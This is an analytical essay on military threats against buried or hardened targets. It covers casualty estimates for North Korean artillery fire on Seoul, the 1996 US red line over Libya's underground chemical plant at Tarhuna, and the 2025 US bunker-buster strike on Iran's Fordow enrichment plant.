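| Cavazos | Opening volley, mainly at military targets | About 2,900 casualties, mostly soldiers |
| Cavazos | Opening volley at Seoul's population | About 29,700 civilian casualties |
| RAND, 2020 | One hour of fire on Seoul | 87,600 to 130,000 casualties, of whom 6,620 to 10,680 die |
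| Anderson and Press | Attack on Seoul during a crisis | About 2,600 deaths |
| Anderson and Press | Surprise attack by unexpectedly capable forces | About 4,600 deaths |
| Anderson and Press | Retaliation after the allies strike the guns first | 700 to 1,100 deaths |

Anderson and Press say their results are between a tenth and a hundredth of common estimates. That is true of the popular figures, and of Cavazos's estimate if all his casualties are deaths, as Anderson and Press assume. But RAND's estimate of deaths is only about 2.5 to 4 times theirs.

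Anderson and Press's death toll depends most on how many people they assume each shell kills. They assume that an explosion kills a tenth of the people within 10 metres, and that the shells fall on crowded neighbourhoods with 31,862 people per square kilometre. A circle with a 10-metre radius covers 314 square metres, so it contains about ten people, and each shell that explodes kills about one. A volley from 162 launchers, with 12 or 22 rockets each and a quarter of them duds, causes between about 1,500 and 2,700 explosions, which is why more than 2,000 of the 2,600 deaths in their crisis scenario come almost at once.

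Cavazos assumes that a shell kills everyone within 12 metres. At the same population density, that would be about 14 people per shell, which would raise Anderson and Press's estimate from 2,600 deaths to roughly 37,000. This assumption alone is enough to explain the gap between the two studies. The historical evidence supports the lower figure. Anderson and Press looked at eight bombardments of cities, six from the German Blitz on Britain and the others from Sarajevo and Gaza. The radius within which a tenth of people died was between 3 and 5.7 metres, because walls and buildings stop most of the fragments.

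Anderson and Press calculate from RAND's published figures that it used a lethal radius of about 7 metres, which makes its shells less deadly than in their own estimate. RAND's higher total must therefore come from many more shells landing on people who have not yet found cover. That number depends on how long the guns keep firing and how quickly people leave the streets.

Counter-battery fire, or fire aimed at the enemy's guns, determines the first of these. Cavazos assumes that North Korea would lose 1 per cent of its artillery an hour. Anderson and Press think that rate is long out of date. South Korea and the United States now have satellite-guided rockets and know where the hardened sites are. If one rocket has a 67 per cent chance of disabling a shelter, two have an 89 per cent chance. In a crisis, the first rockets would be in the air ten minutes after the attack began. The North's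 launchers would need about 35 minutes to reload and move before a second large volley, and far fewer would be left to fire it.

By then most people would also be under cover. In Cavazos's analysis, half the population is in shelters after three hours. Anderson and Press, using data on building heights, evacuation drills and the city's 3,224 shelters, estimate that a third of the population would reach safety in ten minutes and two-thirds in twenty. Shelters and counter-battery fire do little to reduce deaths from the first volley, but they keep the death toll from climbing afterwards.

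Duds matter less than the attention they get would suggest. The usual dud rate of 25 per cent comes from 2010, when North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and about 20 of the 80 rounds that hit it failed to explode. Cavazos uses this rate, and so do Anderson and Press, so it cannot explain why they disagree. Lowering it to 15 per cent would increase deaths in the crisis scenario by 13 per cent. Rate of fire has a similarly modest effect. Anderson and Press assume that North Korean crews take 50 per cent longer than normal to do their main tasks, and that units give up after losing three-quarters of their weapons. Together with the duds, these assumptions lower the death toll by 30 to 35 per cent.

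They also varied 35 of their inputs at once, at random, 10,000 times for each version of each scenario. In the crisis scenario, 90 per cent of the runs gave between 470 and 3,887 deaths. That range is only as reliable as the limits they set on each input. Raising the lethal radius from 10 to 15 metres more than doubles the deaths, to 5,788.

### Objections to the low figures

RAND's researchers doubt that the allies could destroy the guns so quickly. A RAND summary of American artillery needs lists a lack of munitions that can penetrate well-built underground positions, from which North Korean crews can fire and quickly return to cover. Anderson and Press reply that South Korea bought its guided rockets with penetrating warheads to destroy such positions. They also tested a case in which half of the buried sites withstood the rockets and aircraft needed eight hours to destroy them. Estimated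 deaths in Seoul rose by only about 300, because the Koksans fire slowly and most people would already have taken shelter.

Another objection is that North Korea may not fight in a way that exposes its guns. Timothy Bonds of RAND, quoted in the International Business Times, says that attacking military targets would force the North to mass its guns and fire several aimed volleys, leaving them open to air strikes. Crews who only want to terrorise a city could fire a few rounds and hide. Anderson and Press accept that mobile launchers would stay hidden longer if they fired less often. They think the tactic would still kill fewer people, because holding fire in the deadly first half hour would give residents time to reach shelter and allied drones and aircraft time to destroy launchers before they fire. But weeks of occasional shelling would also harm the city in ways that a death toll doesn't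 measure.

The low figures also cover only deaths from conventional explosives in Seoul itself. They leave out the injured, damage to property and the wider economy, towns nearer the border, and chemical shells. Barnett counts nearly 6,000 artillery systems within range of major South Korean population centres, whereas Anderson and Press assume 324 aimed at the capital. Anderson and Press argue fairly convincingly that Seoul would survive a barrage. But Perry's concern in 1994 was a war across the whole peninsula, which would be far more destructive. Their model also uses the allied forces of 2024, so it cannot be used to judge whether he was wrong.

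### Making the hostage safer

South Korea and the United States have spent decades reducing the damage the artillery could do. South Korea has built shelters and holds civil defence drills every year, though many residents reportedly don't take them seriously. It has also bought radars that trace a shell back to the gun, more than 200 modern rocket launchers and some 1,300 new howitzers. Meanwhile, North Korea's army has grown short of fuel, spare parts and training. A threat to shell a city weakens unless the state making it improves its guns as fast as the other side improves its defences, whereas bunkers in a hillside last for decades with little upkeep.

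The United States also moved its own forces south. In June 2003 Washington and Seoul announced that American troops based between Seoul and the DMZ would go to bases south of the Han River, which runs through the capital. In 2018 the American headquarters moved from central Seoul to Pyeongtaek, well to the south. These moves left fewer Americans within range of the North's artillery, which reduced what the United States stood to lose by enforcing a red line, but they made Seoul's residents no safer. Some South Koreans worried that Washington would now find it easier to attack Yongbyon.

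Striking first would be the easiest way to reduce deaths in Seoul further, but also the most dangerous. Anderson and Press find that if the allies first hit the hardened sites with about 650 cruise missiles, deaths in a crisis would fall from about 2,600 to 700. Leaders who expected war anyway would therefore have a reason to start it, but doing so would end any chance of avoiding it.

### A believed cost, and then a nuclear one

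People continued to fear Seoul's destruction after the North had lost much of its ability to cause it. In August 2017, when President Donald Trump's administration was reportedly considering military action, his chief strategist, Steve Bannon, told an interviewer that the North's non-nuclear weapons could kill 10 million people in Seoul within half an hour and that "there's no military solution here." His figure is nearly 4,000 times the one Anderson and Press give for a crisis. One adviser's remark cannot show why Trump did not attack, but a leader who believed the figure would have been deterred as much as if it were true.

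A target has good reason to encourage such beliefs, and North Korea could do so simply by repeating its threat, which foreign newspapers then reported. But better information can remove this kind of protection. If Washington came to accept the lower estimates, C would fall even if the artillery itself had not changed. Pyongyang presumably knows more than outsiders do about the state of its artillery, and Anderson and Press suggest that this may help explain why it gave up so much to get nuclear weapons.

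North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, crossing the line that the 1994 plan was meant to enforce. The dispute over lethal radii and duds now matters much less. RAND's *Uncertainties in the North Korean Nuclear Threat* says that a nuclear attack on a city such as Seoul could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, and *Countering the Risks of North Korean Nuclear Weapons* (Bennett, Choi and colleagues, 2021) puts the toll from even a few weapons on South Korean or American cities in the millions. When the possible losses are this large, the threat does not have to be very believable. In the earlier example, a 30 per cent chance of losing 200 added 60 to the expected loss from a strike. A 1.2 per cent chance of losing 5,000 adds the same amount.

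North Korea's nuclear weapons also make it riskier for the allies to use the advantage they have built up over its artillery. Perry said in 2017 that he did not expect North Korea to answer an air strike with a nuclear attack, since its leaders want to survive, but that they might use the weapons in desperation if they were losing a conventional war. Anderson and Press also worry that if allied rockets destroyed the guns as fast as their model predicts, the front-line army might collapse within hours, and the leadership would have to decide very quickly whether to use nuclear weapons to stop the war. North Korea's 2022 nuclear doctrine allows it to use them first, including when its leadership faces an imminent threat.

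## Libya's underground chemical plant at Tarhuna

In April 1996, less than two years after the crisis over Yongbyon, William Perry drew a red line against Libya. American intelligence believed that Libya was building a chemical weapons plant inside a mountain near Tarhuna, about 60 kilometres south-east of Tripoli, and Perry said the United States would not let it open. Later that month, one of the Pentagon's top scientists admitted that no ordinary bomb could reach the plant. The digging stopped within a year, even though Libya seemed to have found a way to avoid the threat. The reasons are still unclear.

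### Why Libya went underground

Libya's first chemical weapons plant stood above ground at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, disguised as a pharmaceutical factory. According to *Libya Chemical Facilities*, by the American non-proliferation group NTI, Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles defended it, and companies in Germany, Belgium, France, Italy and Japan supplied technology and materials. The Reagan administration revealed the plant's purpose in autumn 1988, and Washington threatened air strikes the next year. In March 1990 Libyan workers faked a fire by painting scorch marks on the buildings and burning piles of tyres, and Libya shut the plant later that year. Jeffrey Lewis, an American non-proliferation scholar, suggests in Arms Control Wonk's *Tarhuna CW Facility* (2007) that the fire may have been an excuse for giving in to the pressure.

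The US State Department thought that work at Tarhuna began in about 1992. It expected the plant to be a rearranged version of Rabta that would make blister agents such as mustard, which burns the skin and lungs, and perhaps nerve agents, which are far deadlier. American officials called the site "Rabta-II", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*. NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* describes two tunnels, 60 to 140 metres long, lined with reinforced concrete and covered by about 30 metres of sandstone.

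Libya therefore started digging about four years before Perry's warning, so the warning cannot have been the cause. The exposure of Rabta and the threat to bomb it are a much more likely cause, though the only evidence for that is the order of events.

Digging into a mountain is hard to hide. *Libya Reportedly Building Another Chemical Weapons Plant*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times in February 1993, said that American intelligence agencies had identified the plant and that Libya was disguising it as part of a water project. Washington had detected the plant within about a year of the start of work, but took another three years to threaten force publicly. In the meantime it tried to persuade foreign suppliers and technicians to stay away, according to *Wise Up, Mr. Kadafi*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from the weeks after Perry's warning.

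### Perry's warning

Early in 1996 John Deutch, the director of the CIA, told Congress that Tarhuna would be the world's largest underground chemical weapons plant. But in April Lieutenant General Patrick Hughes, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that it would have roughly the same capacity as the plant at Rabta.

Perry stated the red line on 3 April, during a visit to Egypt. He had just shown President Hosni Mubarak photographs of the site and told him the weapons would threaten Libya's neighbours, including Egypt, more than the United States. In the official transcript, USIS's *Perry Media Availability, Ismailia, Egypt* (1996), a reporter asks whether the United States will allow the plant to open, and Perry answers "No." Asked about military force, he says, "I wouldn't rule anything out or anything in." He also says production is not imminent.

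Eight days later, a reporter asked whether anyone had told Libya that it faced a possible attack, according to the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1996). Perry replied that Libya could consider his earlier statement a warning if it liked, and that he had sent no other message, directly or through anyone else. He had drawn the line at opening the plant, so Libya could keep digging and installing equipment without crossing it.

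### The bomb that could reach it

The Pentagon was already giving conflicting accounts of whether it could carry out the threat. At the same briefing on 11 April, a reporter said that senior defence officials were admitting they had no weapon that could successfully attack the plant. According to the US Department of Defense transcript, Hughes replied that American capabilities would be adequate when the time came and that there were ways to attack such a site other than dropping a bomb on it. Ashton Carter, who had helped plan a strike on Yongbyon, would not concede that Tarhuna was out of reach, but gave no details. The next day, the Los Angeles Times story *U.S. Hints It Would Bomb Libyan Weapons Facility* reported that the administration said it had the weapons to destroy the plant.

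On 23 April Harold Smith, Perry's assistant for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, told reporters that the United States could destroy the Tarhuna plant only with a nuclear weapon. He said the B-61 would be "the nuclear weapon of choice", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Only A-Bomb Could Destroy Libya Plant, Scientist Says*. He meant the B61-11, a version of an existing nuclear bomb with a casing strong enough to drive into the ground before it explodes, which sends much more of the shock into the rock than an explosion at the surface.

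The Pentagon retreated in two steps. That afternoon its spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, told another *DoD News Briefing* (1996) that talk of military options, especially nuclear ones, was premature. He said that diplomacy and pressure on suppliers would come first, and that the plant would probably not be working for at least a year. When reporters pressed him on whether the nuclear option remained as a last resort, he neither confirmed it nor ruled it out.

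According to Arms Control Wonk, Perry went further in a later statement at Maxwell Air Force Base. He said he would never recommend using a nuclear weapon against a target such as Tarhuna, but that the United States might use one in response to a chemical or biological attack. The nuclear threat now applied to the use of the plant's weapons rather than to the plant itself. The Arms Control Association's *Air Force Deploys 'New' Earth Penetrating Warhead* likewise describes Smith's suggestion as "subsequently repudiated".

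The dates only weakly support the idea that the United States built the B61-11 for Tarhuna. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, which opposed the bomb, Smith asked for alternatives to an older weapon, the B53, in October 1993, and Deutch, then deputy defence secretary, approved the B61 plan in February 1995. Both decisions came after the first reports of the plant, so the site may have influenced them. But Bacon said the Pentagon had been working on weapons for deeply buried targets for well over ten years. The first B61-11 entered the stockpile in January 1997, according to a chronology from Nukestrat, a website on nuclear weapons.

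Burying the plant left Washington with two bad options. With ordinary bombs, p in the inequality was close to zero. A nuclear bomb would have raised p but added a huge amount to C. It would have been the first nuclear weapon used in war since 1945, and its target would have been a factory that had not yet opened. The United States had also promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless they attacked alongside a nuclear power. It had reaffirmed that promise in 1995, and Libya had been a member since 1975.

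The Pentagon was working on a conventional alternative but was behind schedule. Bacon explained that blasting open a working chemical plant could contaminate a large area, so the aim was a bomb that would burn the contents and seal the site at once. The first two tests failed. Smith expected a third by the end of 1996 and said the weapon might need two more years after that. Hughes did not expect the plant to be fully working until after April 1997, so Libya might have run it for a year and a half before a suitable weapon was ready. The United States eventually built a very large conventional penetrator, but by then its main concern was Fordow.

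### How the work stopped

Egypt was a natural go-between because it bordered Libya and one of its state companies made medicines at Rabta in a joint venture. Mubarak had asked Perry for a detailed intelligence briefing, and in late May the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, visited him in Cairo. According to a Reuters summary of 26 May in Pike (1996), *Tarhunah chemical weapons facility*, Gaddafi told Mubarak that the American photographs were faked, which conceded nothing. He may have said something different in private, and it is uncertain whether Egyptian mediation changed his plans.

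*Libya Said to Halt Work on Controversial Chemical Plant* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997) records that John Holum, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told reporters on 19 March 1997 that construction had halted, according to the latest reports. A State Department spokesman, Jamie Rubin, repeated in December that work had ceased. Libya had always denied building the plant, so it could hardly announce that it had stopped. In 1999 another State Department official, Ronald Neumann, was more cautious, saying that Washington had "certainly believed at times" that Libya meant to make chemical weapons there, but that it could not monitor the site from day to day.

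Better evidence came after Libya publicly gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on 19 December 2003 and agreed to inspections. Hart and Kile, in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, list what it declared in early 2004: 23.62 tonnes of mustard, 3,563 empty bombs, thousands of tonnes of ingredients, two storage sites and the inactive plant at Rabta. Tarhuna was not on the list, and they write that American and British officials apparently found no underground plant there.

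### Was it a chemical plant?

If the tunnels really belonged to a water project, Libya gave up no chemical plant when it stopped work on them. Lewis takes this possibility seriously. He found the site on Google Earth by following the Pentagon's drawing, so something was there, but the unfinished tunnels could have been meant for either a water project or a chemical plant.

The best evidence for a plant comes from Donald Mahley, the American official who ran the disarmament work in Libya. He reported that Libya had imported equipment for a second facility but left it uninstalled in its shipping crates. Arms Control Wonk notes that this equipment may have been meant for the second of two production lines Libya declared at Rabta, and that Mahley does not say when Libya bought it.

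Libya's failure to declare Tarhuna is weaker evidence than it appears. According to Hart and Kile's summary, the Chemical Weapons Convention counts a site as a production facility if it has produced chemical weapons at any time since 1946, so an empty tunnel might not qualify.

American intelligence had been right about the purpose of Rabta, and reportedly knew the thickness of its walls and the layout of its sewers, but it was less reliable on quantities. The Pentagon's report of April 1996 attributed 100 tonnes of blister and nerve agents to Rabta, about four times what Libya later declared. Some of the difference may be mustard that Libya had already destroyed, since a Russian intelligence report of 1993 mentioned unconfirmed information that about 50 tonnes had been destroyed. Hughes personally vouched for the intelligence on Tarhuna. A chemical plant remains the most likely explanation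 for the tunnels, but nobody has publicly proved it.

### Why Libya might have given up

The main evidence that Perry's threat worked is that Libya stopped within a year of it. However, American officials had said publicly that conventional bombs would not work and had then ruled out the nuclear one, which counts against this explanation. Still, a target with little to gain may give way to a small risk. In the earlier example, a target that stood to gain 50 could accept up to a one-in-three chance of a strike. If it stood to gain only 5, the limit would fall to about one in twenty.

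Tarhuna may well have been worth that little to Libya. Its prime minister later said the weapons programmes had used up scarce resources for limited military and political benefit, although by then he was defending the decision to abandon them. Libya also had reason to think the risk was more than zero. Hughes had hinted at other ways of attacking the site, and a United Nations (1996) document that appears to be Libya's protest to the Security Council calls a nuclear strike "not unlikely". This claim may have been propaganda, since Libya wanted other governments to condemn the United States.

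Supply controls are the main rival explanation. Bacon said that pressure on supplier countries had stopped a chemical weapons project in Libya before and could do so again. During the early and mid-1990s Germany prosecuted several businessmen for selling Libya equipment it could adapt to make nerve agents. UN sanctions, imposed over the bombing of two airliners, made trade harder still. But Hughes admitted that while some shipments had been stopped, others had got through. The crates and the large stocks of ingredients Libya still held in 2004 suggest the same. Four years of pressure on suppliers before Perry spoke had also failed to stop the digging.

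Technical problems could partly explain why Libya did not finish Tarhuna. Libyan chemists made small amounts of the nerve agents sarin and soman in the laboratory, but engineers could not scale up production. Libya could make mustard agent, as it had already done at Rabta. If it wanted Tarhuna mainly for nerve agents, the failure to scale up would have removed much of the reason to finish the plant.

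No Libyan account of the decision has settled which of these mattered most, and they are hard to separate because the United States applied the threat and the supply pressure together. FAS attributes the setbacks at both Rabta and Tarhuna to intense public scrutiny. This is plausible because publicity gave Perry a named target for his threat and made it harder for foreign companies to claim that they did not know what they were supplying. The rock over Tarhuna did not protect Libya from the supply pressure, because its chemical weapons programme depended on imported equipment and ingredients that a foreign government could still stop at a factory or a port.

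## Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow and the bomb built to reach it

In 1996 the Pentagon had no conventional bomb that could reach the tunnels at Tarhuna. By June 2025 it had one, and American bombers used it against Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain near Qom.

Fordow enriched uranium with gas centrifuges. As the gas spins, the heavier U-238 drifts outwards, leaving slightly more U-235 near the centre. Each machine changes the mixture very little, so engineers connect hundreds of them in cascades. Most of the work comes early. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are U-235. Reaching 5 per cent, a typical level for power stations, means removing about 860 of the other atoms, assuming none of the seven is lost. Reaching 20 per cent means removing another 105, 60 per cent another 23, and 90 per cent only about four more. A country that already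 holds 60 per cent uranium can therefore enrich it to 90 per cent in a small hall. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, while Iran had planned some 50,000 for its main plant at Natanz. Even so, the Institute for Science and International Security, David Albright's research group, estimated in early June 2025 that Fordow could turn Iran's existing stock into enough weapon-grade uranium for nine bombs in three weeks.

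### The threats and the digging

Iran began work at Fordow in 2006, according to experts cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘15 Years of Incredible Work’*. Israel's Begin Doctrine was then 25 years old, and President George W. Bush had told Israeli television in August 2005 that all options were on the table if diplomacy with Iran failed.

Both threats came before the digging. In 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it had set up protected back-up sites because of threats of military attack, and that Natanz was among the places under threat. This explanation was convenient for a government whose secret had just been exposed, but it is more direct evidence of motive than anyone has found for Tarhuna.

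Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced the plant's existence at a summit in Pittsburgh on 25 September 2009, four days after Iran had sent the IAEA a short notice about it. American officials said they had been watching the site for years. The threatening states then had about two years in which they could have attacked a known site before it began enriching uranium in late 2011, but the tunnels were already there.

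Red lines became more specific in 2012. In March Obama said his policy was to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, not to contain it afterwards. In September Netanyahu drew his line at the amount of uranium enriched to 20 per cent that Iran would need, after further enrichment, for one bomb. For a while Iran stayed below that amount by converting some of the enriched gas into solid oxide. The line did not limit centrifuges, and Iran kept adding them at its protected plant at Fordow.

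Under a 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow but kept about 1,000 centrifuges there. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019. Enrichment there reached 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent in November 2022.

### The zone of immunity

Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister from 2007 to 2013, warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity", after which an attack could no longer stop its programme. In a CNN interview in November 2011, he suggested this was less than a year away. He was concerned that Iran was duplicating its facilities and spreading them over more sites, as well as burying them. Fordow was the most urgent case, because Israel's heaviest bunker-busting bombs weighed about 5,000 pounds and it had no aircraft that could carry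 the 30,000-pound American one.

The zone therefore began earlier for Israel than for the United States. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that stopping the programme is worth 200 to Israel and 100 to the United States, and that either would lose 60 by striking. Before Iran moves its centrifuges into the mountain, Israel has a 0.6 chance of success. Its expected gain of 120 exceeds the loss of 60, so its threat is believable. Afterwards its chance falls to 0.1 and its expected gain to 20, so it can no longer enforce the line, even though it values success twice as much as the United States does. The United States, with a heavier bomb and a 0.7 chance, has an expected gain of 70 and can still enforce the line, but only by a small margin.

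This difference gave the two allies opposite views about timing. Israel had a reason to attack before its chance disappeared. The Obama administration expected to be able to strike later, so it could wait to see whether sanctions and diplomacy worked. If Israel waited too, it would have to rely on an American promise of the kind Schelling doubted. A later president might share Israel's aim but decide that a war was not worth it.

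The United States' ability to strike was also uncertain at the time. In January 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that Pentagon officials doubted their new bomb could destroy Iran's most heavily protected sites, and that they had asked Congress for about $82 million to improve it. But in April 2015 Ashton Carter, by then defense secretary, said the United States could destroy Iran's programme. If the earlier doubts were right, Fordow may have been nearly immune to attack by either country for part of the time between 2012 and 2015.

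### Ninety metres of rock

Published estimates usually put Fordow's halls under 80 to 90 metres of rock. Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) puts the depth at about 300 feet (91 metres). The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, the bomb the United States used there, weighs 13.6 tonnes and has a thick steel case. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, its fuse sets it off an estimated 200 feet (61 metres) underground. The actual depth depends on the material, and hard, unbroken rock stops the bomb much sooner than soil does.

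On those figures, one bomb dropped on the mountainside would stop about 30 metres above the halls. Its shock might still damage them, but to be confident of wrecking them the attacker would have to drop a second bomb into the hole made by the first, and perhaps a third. Each would have to follow almost the same path through broken rock.

The planners found an easier way in through the ventilation shafts, which Iran had cut through the mountain to bring in fresh air and remove exhaust. The Jerusalem Post's *Inside operation midnight hammer* describes a plan to send the force of the bombs down these shafts, with the timing and depth of each explosion calculated in advance. This meant the bombs had less rock to get through, but the planners needed to know where the shafts led and what lay at the bottom.

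In 2009 an analyst at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, received photographs of a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. A second officer soon joined him. For more than 15 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they studied the digging, the geology, the discarded rock, the ventilation and electrical systems, and the equipment going in and out.

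The Air Force and the agency had been developing the GBU-57 since 2004, two years before Iran started work on Fordow, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, simplified this history on 26 June 2025 when he said that these analysts began working with industry to develop the bomb because they realised the United States had no weapon that could adequately hit Fordow. The plant probably influenced the later versions of the bomb more than the decision to build it.

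| Year | Fordow | The bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | | Development under way |
| 2006 | Iran starts work | |
| 2009 | Obama reveals the plant | Analysts begin studying the site |
| 2011 | Enrichment begins | Air Force receives its first bombs |
| 2012 | More centrifuges go in | Pentagon seeks money for improvements |
| 2020 | Enrichment continues after the 2015 deal breaks down | A test that the Pentagon later showed on video |
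| 2025 | The United States attacks | First use in war |

Caine described hundreds of test shots and many drops of full-scale bombs on realistic targets. He also claimed that, early on, the programme secretly used more supercomputer time than anyone else in the country. A former B-2 pilot said the bomb used in 2025 was very different from the first prototype, according to *«يا للهول... إنها طهران!»... طيارو «بي-2» يروون كواليس ضرب «فوردو»*, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat's retelling of the bomber crews' accounts.

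Not knowing a site's interior layout limits such a bomb as much as the site's depth does. The War Zone's *B-2 Spirits Join Iran Air War, Pummel Underground Missile Caves* questions how well the GBU-57 would work against Iran's missile caves, because walls divide them into compartments and an attacker would need very good intelligence to place each bomb. The Americans had more than a decade to collect that intelligence on Fordow, which could not be moved.

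### The concrete over the shafts

In November 2026, pilots from both the attacking bombers and the decoys spoke publicly about the mission under pseudonyms. Gordon (2026) interviewed them for *B-2 Pilots Tell the Story of Operation Midnight Hammer* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Planning had picked up again in August 2024, Asharq Al-Awsat reports, after the IAEA announced that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had grown. At that point the Pentagon only sent B-2s, partly as a message to Tehran, to strike an underground weapons store in Yemen belonging to the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran. In spring 2025, with nuclear talks stalling, an officer whom the magazine calls Oscar was ordered to plan the attack on Iran, and within a week 50 to 60 specialists were working on it. Ground crews later had nearly a week to assemble and load the bombs, according to the 131st Bomb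 Wing's *SecAF, CSAF visit Whiteman AFB following Operation Midnight Hammer*.

Israel went to war with Iran on 13 June and quickly took control of the air. Its F-35s and F-15s destroyed many of the defences that American planners had expected to face. In *B-2 pilots reveal how Israeli strikes cleared path for US attack*, Weiss (2026) quotes the US mission's lead pilot, "Alpha", as saying this made the flight "a lot safer for us". Israel could not destroy Fordow itself, but it had taken on some of the effort and risk of a US attack.

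The war also gave Iran nine days' notice, and in that time Iran covered the ventilation shafts with concrete. This presumably made the plant harder to run, which may be why Iran had not done it before.

The concrete caps forced the planners to change the order of the attack, so that the first bomber would break the caps and the others could strike what lay beneath. The planners settled the final plan only 16 hours before take-off, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and then changed it again while the pilots slept. Oscar said the crews had studied the old plan and loved it. Reserve personnel had to enter the changes.

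In the new sequence at one shaft, Caine said, the first bomb would tear off the cap and the next four would enter the shaft at more than 1,000 feet per second, Janes reported. At that speed a bomb covers 90 metres in about 0.3 seconds, so its fuse has to be very precise to set it off in the hall. The four bombs went down at slightly different angles to reach different parts of the plant, according to PBS's *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes*. Each of the two shafts had a sixth bomb in reserve in case another failed, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

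A rough calculation illustrates how much the concrete could have mattered. Suppose each bomb had a 0.9 chance of working and, without a cap, any four of the six bombs for each shaft would have been enough. The chance of success would then have been 0.98 at one shaft and 0.97 at both. If each cap took one bomb to break, five of the six would have had to work, and those chances would have fallen to 0.89 and 0.78. If each cap took two, all twelve bombs would have had to work, and the chance of success at both shafts would have been only 0.28.

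The real odds are not public, and fewer than four bombs might have done enough damage. But a few days of pouring concrete could have made a large difference if the Americans had not noticed it or had no extra bombs. Janes reports that American intelligence knew how thick each cap was.

### The night of the strike

Seven B-2s left Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri just after midnight on 21 June and flew east without radio contact for most of the way. Other B-2s flew west as decoys, and the press speculated they were heading for Guam or Diego Garcia. About 125 aircraft took part in the operation. Fighters flew ahead of the bombers over Iran and fired about 30 weapons at Iranian air defences, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

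The lead bomber released two bombs over Fordow at 2:10 a.m. Iranian time on 22 June, the second as a backup in case the first failed to break the concrete. One of the bomber's pilots told the magazine that the margin for error was no more than 15 seconds. Six bombers dropped 12 bombs on Fordow, and the seventh dropped two on Natanz. Tomahawk cruise missiles from a submarine hit the third nuclear site, Isfahan, last to avoid giving the operation away. Caine said the following morning that the strikes on all three sites took 25 minutes.

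As the crews left, they heard cockpit warnings that they were being fired on, but later reviews found that Iran had not fired at the bombers. Long War Journal's *US strike inflicts “severe damage and destruction” on 3 Iranian nuclear facilities* (2025) reports that Iranian fighters did not take off either, and that the whole operation used 75 guided weapons, including the 14 penetrators. The bombers' round trip took 37 hours.

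### How much the bombs destroyed

Within a day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the United States had "devastated" Iran's nuclear programme. Caine was slightly more cautious, saying that initial assessments indicated "extremely severe damage and destruction" at all three sites, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*.

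Days later a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report suggested that the strikes had set Iran back by only a few months. Hegseth attacked the press for its coverage, while a senior official at the agency called the assessment preliminary, according to CBS News. CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought Iran could have some centrifuges spinning again within months.

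Some of these estimates conflict less than they seem, because they measure different things. Iran could take years to rebuild Fordow and still install a few hundred centrifuges somewhere else within months. How soon it could make a bomb would also depend on whether it still had its enriched uranium. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate covered the whole programme and came very early, when analysts were working mostly from satellite images and intercepted messages. Caine's evidence was stronger on whether the bombs reached their aim points than on what they did inside. He said all the weapons went where they should and exploded, but left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies.

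The evidence that the plant itself was severely damaged is fairly good. Centrifuges spin so fast that strong vibration can wreck them, so the bombs did not have to collapse the halls to stop enrichment. Grossi said four days after the strike that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working. Weiss quotes Albright as telling Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2026 that Iran's centrifuge programme "as it was, no longer exists". Albright was speaking after a second American air campaign against Iran, so his judgement may not rest on the 2025 strike alone. Gordon's article still leaves the exact damage uncertain, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

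### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the war began. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The uranium was in small cylinders that a truck could carry, and inspectors could no longer check where they were.

Satellite images showed trucks outside Fordow in the days before the strike, and outside experts worried that Iran was removing uranium and perhaps equipment. Good Morning America (2025) reports that journalists asked Hegseth about this twice at the Pentagon on 26 June. He said he had no information that Iran had moved any uranium from Fordow. Trump said the vehicles belonged to workers covering the shafts with concrete. That fits Caine's account of the caps, but the same trucks could have brought concrete and taken uranium away.

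Many officials and experts believed that much of the uranium was at another site, in tunnels at Isfahan. Caine reportedly told senators that the United States had not used its big bunker-busting bombs there because the tunnels were too deep for them to work. Neither he nor Hegseth told reporters whether Iran might have moved material out of Isfahan or Natanz.

Iraq had moved nuclear fuel to safety in 1991. Centrifuges in a hall under a mountain are hard to move quickly, so rock is their main protection. Enriched uranium is easy to move, and nine days of war gave Iran time to move it. A surprise attack would have left Iran less time, but the bombers would have faced air defences that Israel had not yet destroyed.

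### What the rock cost each attacker

The nine days before the American strike are good evidence that Barak was right and burial had put Fordow out of Israel's reach. Israel controlled the sky and was already at war, so one more raid would have added little to the risks it was already taking. Israel badly damaged Natanz and hit Isfahan, but the IAEA saw no damage to Fordow's underground plant. Israel might have sent commandos, but that would have been very risky. It might also have attacked the entrances and power supply, but Iran could have repaired that damage.

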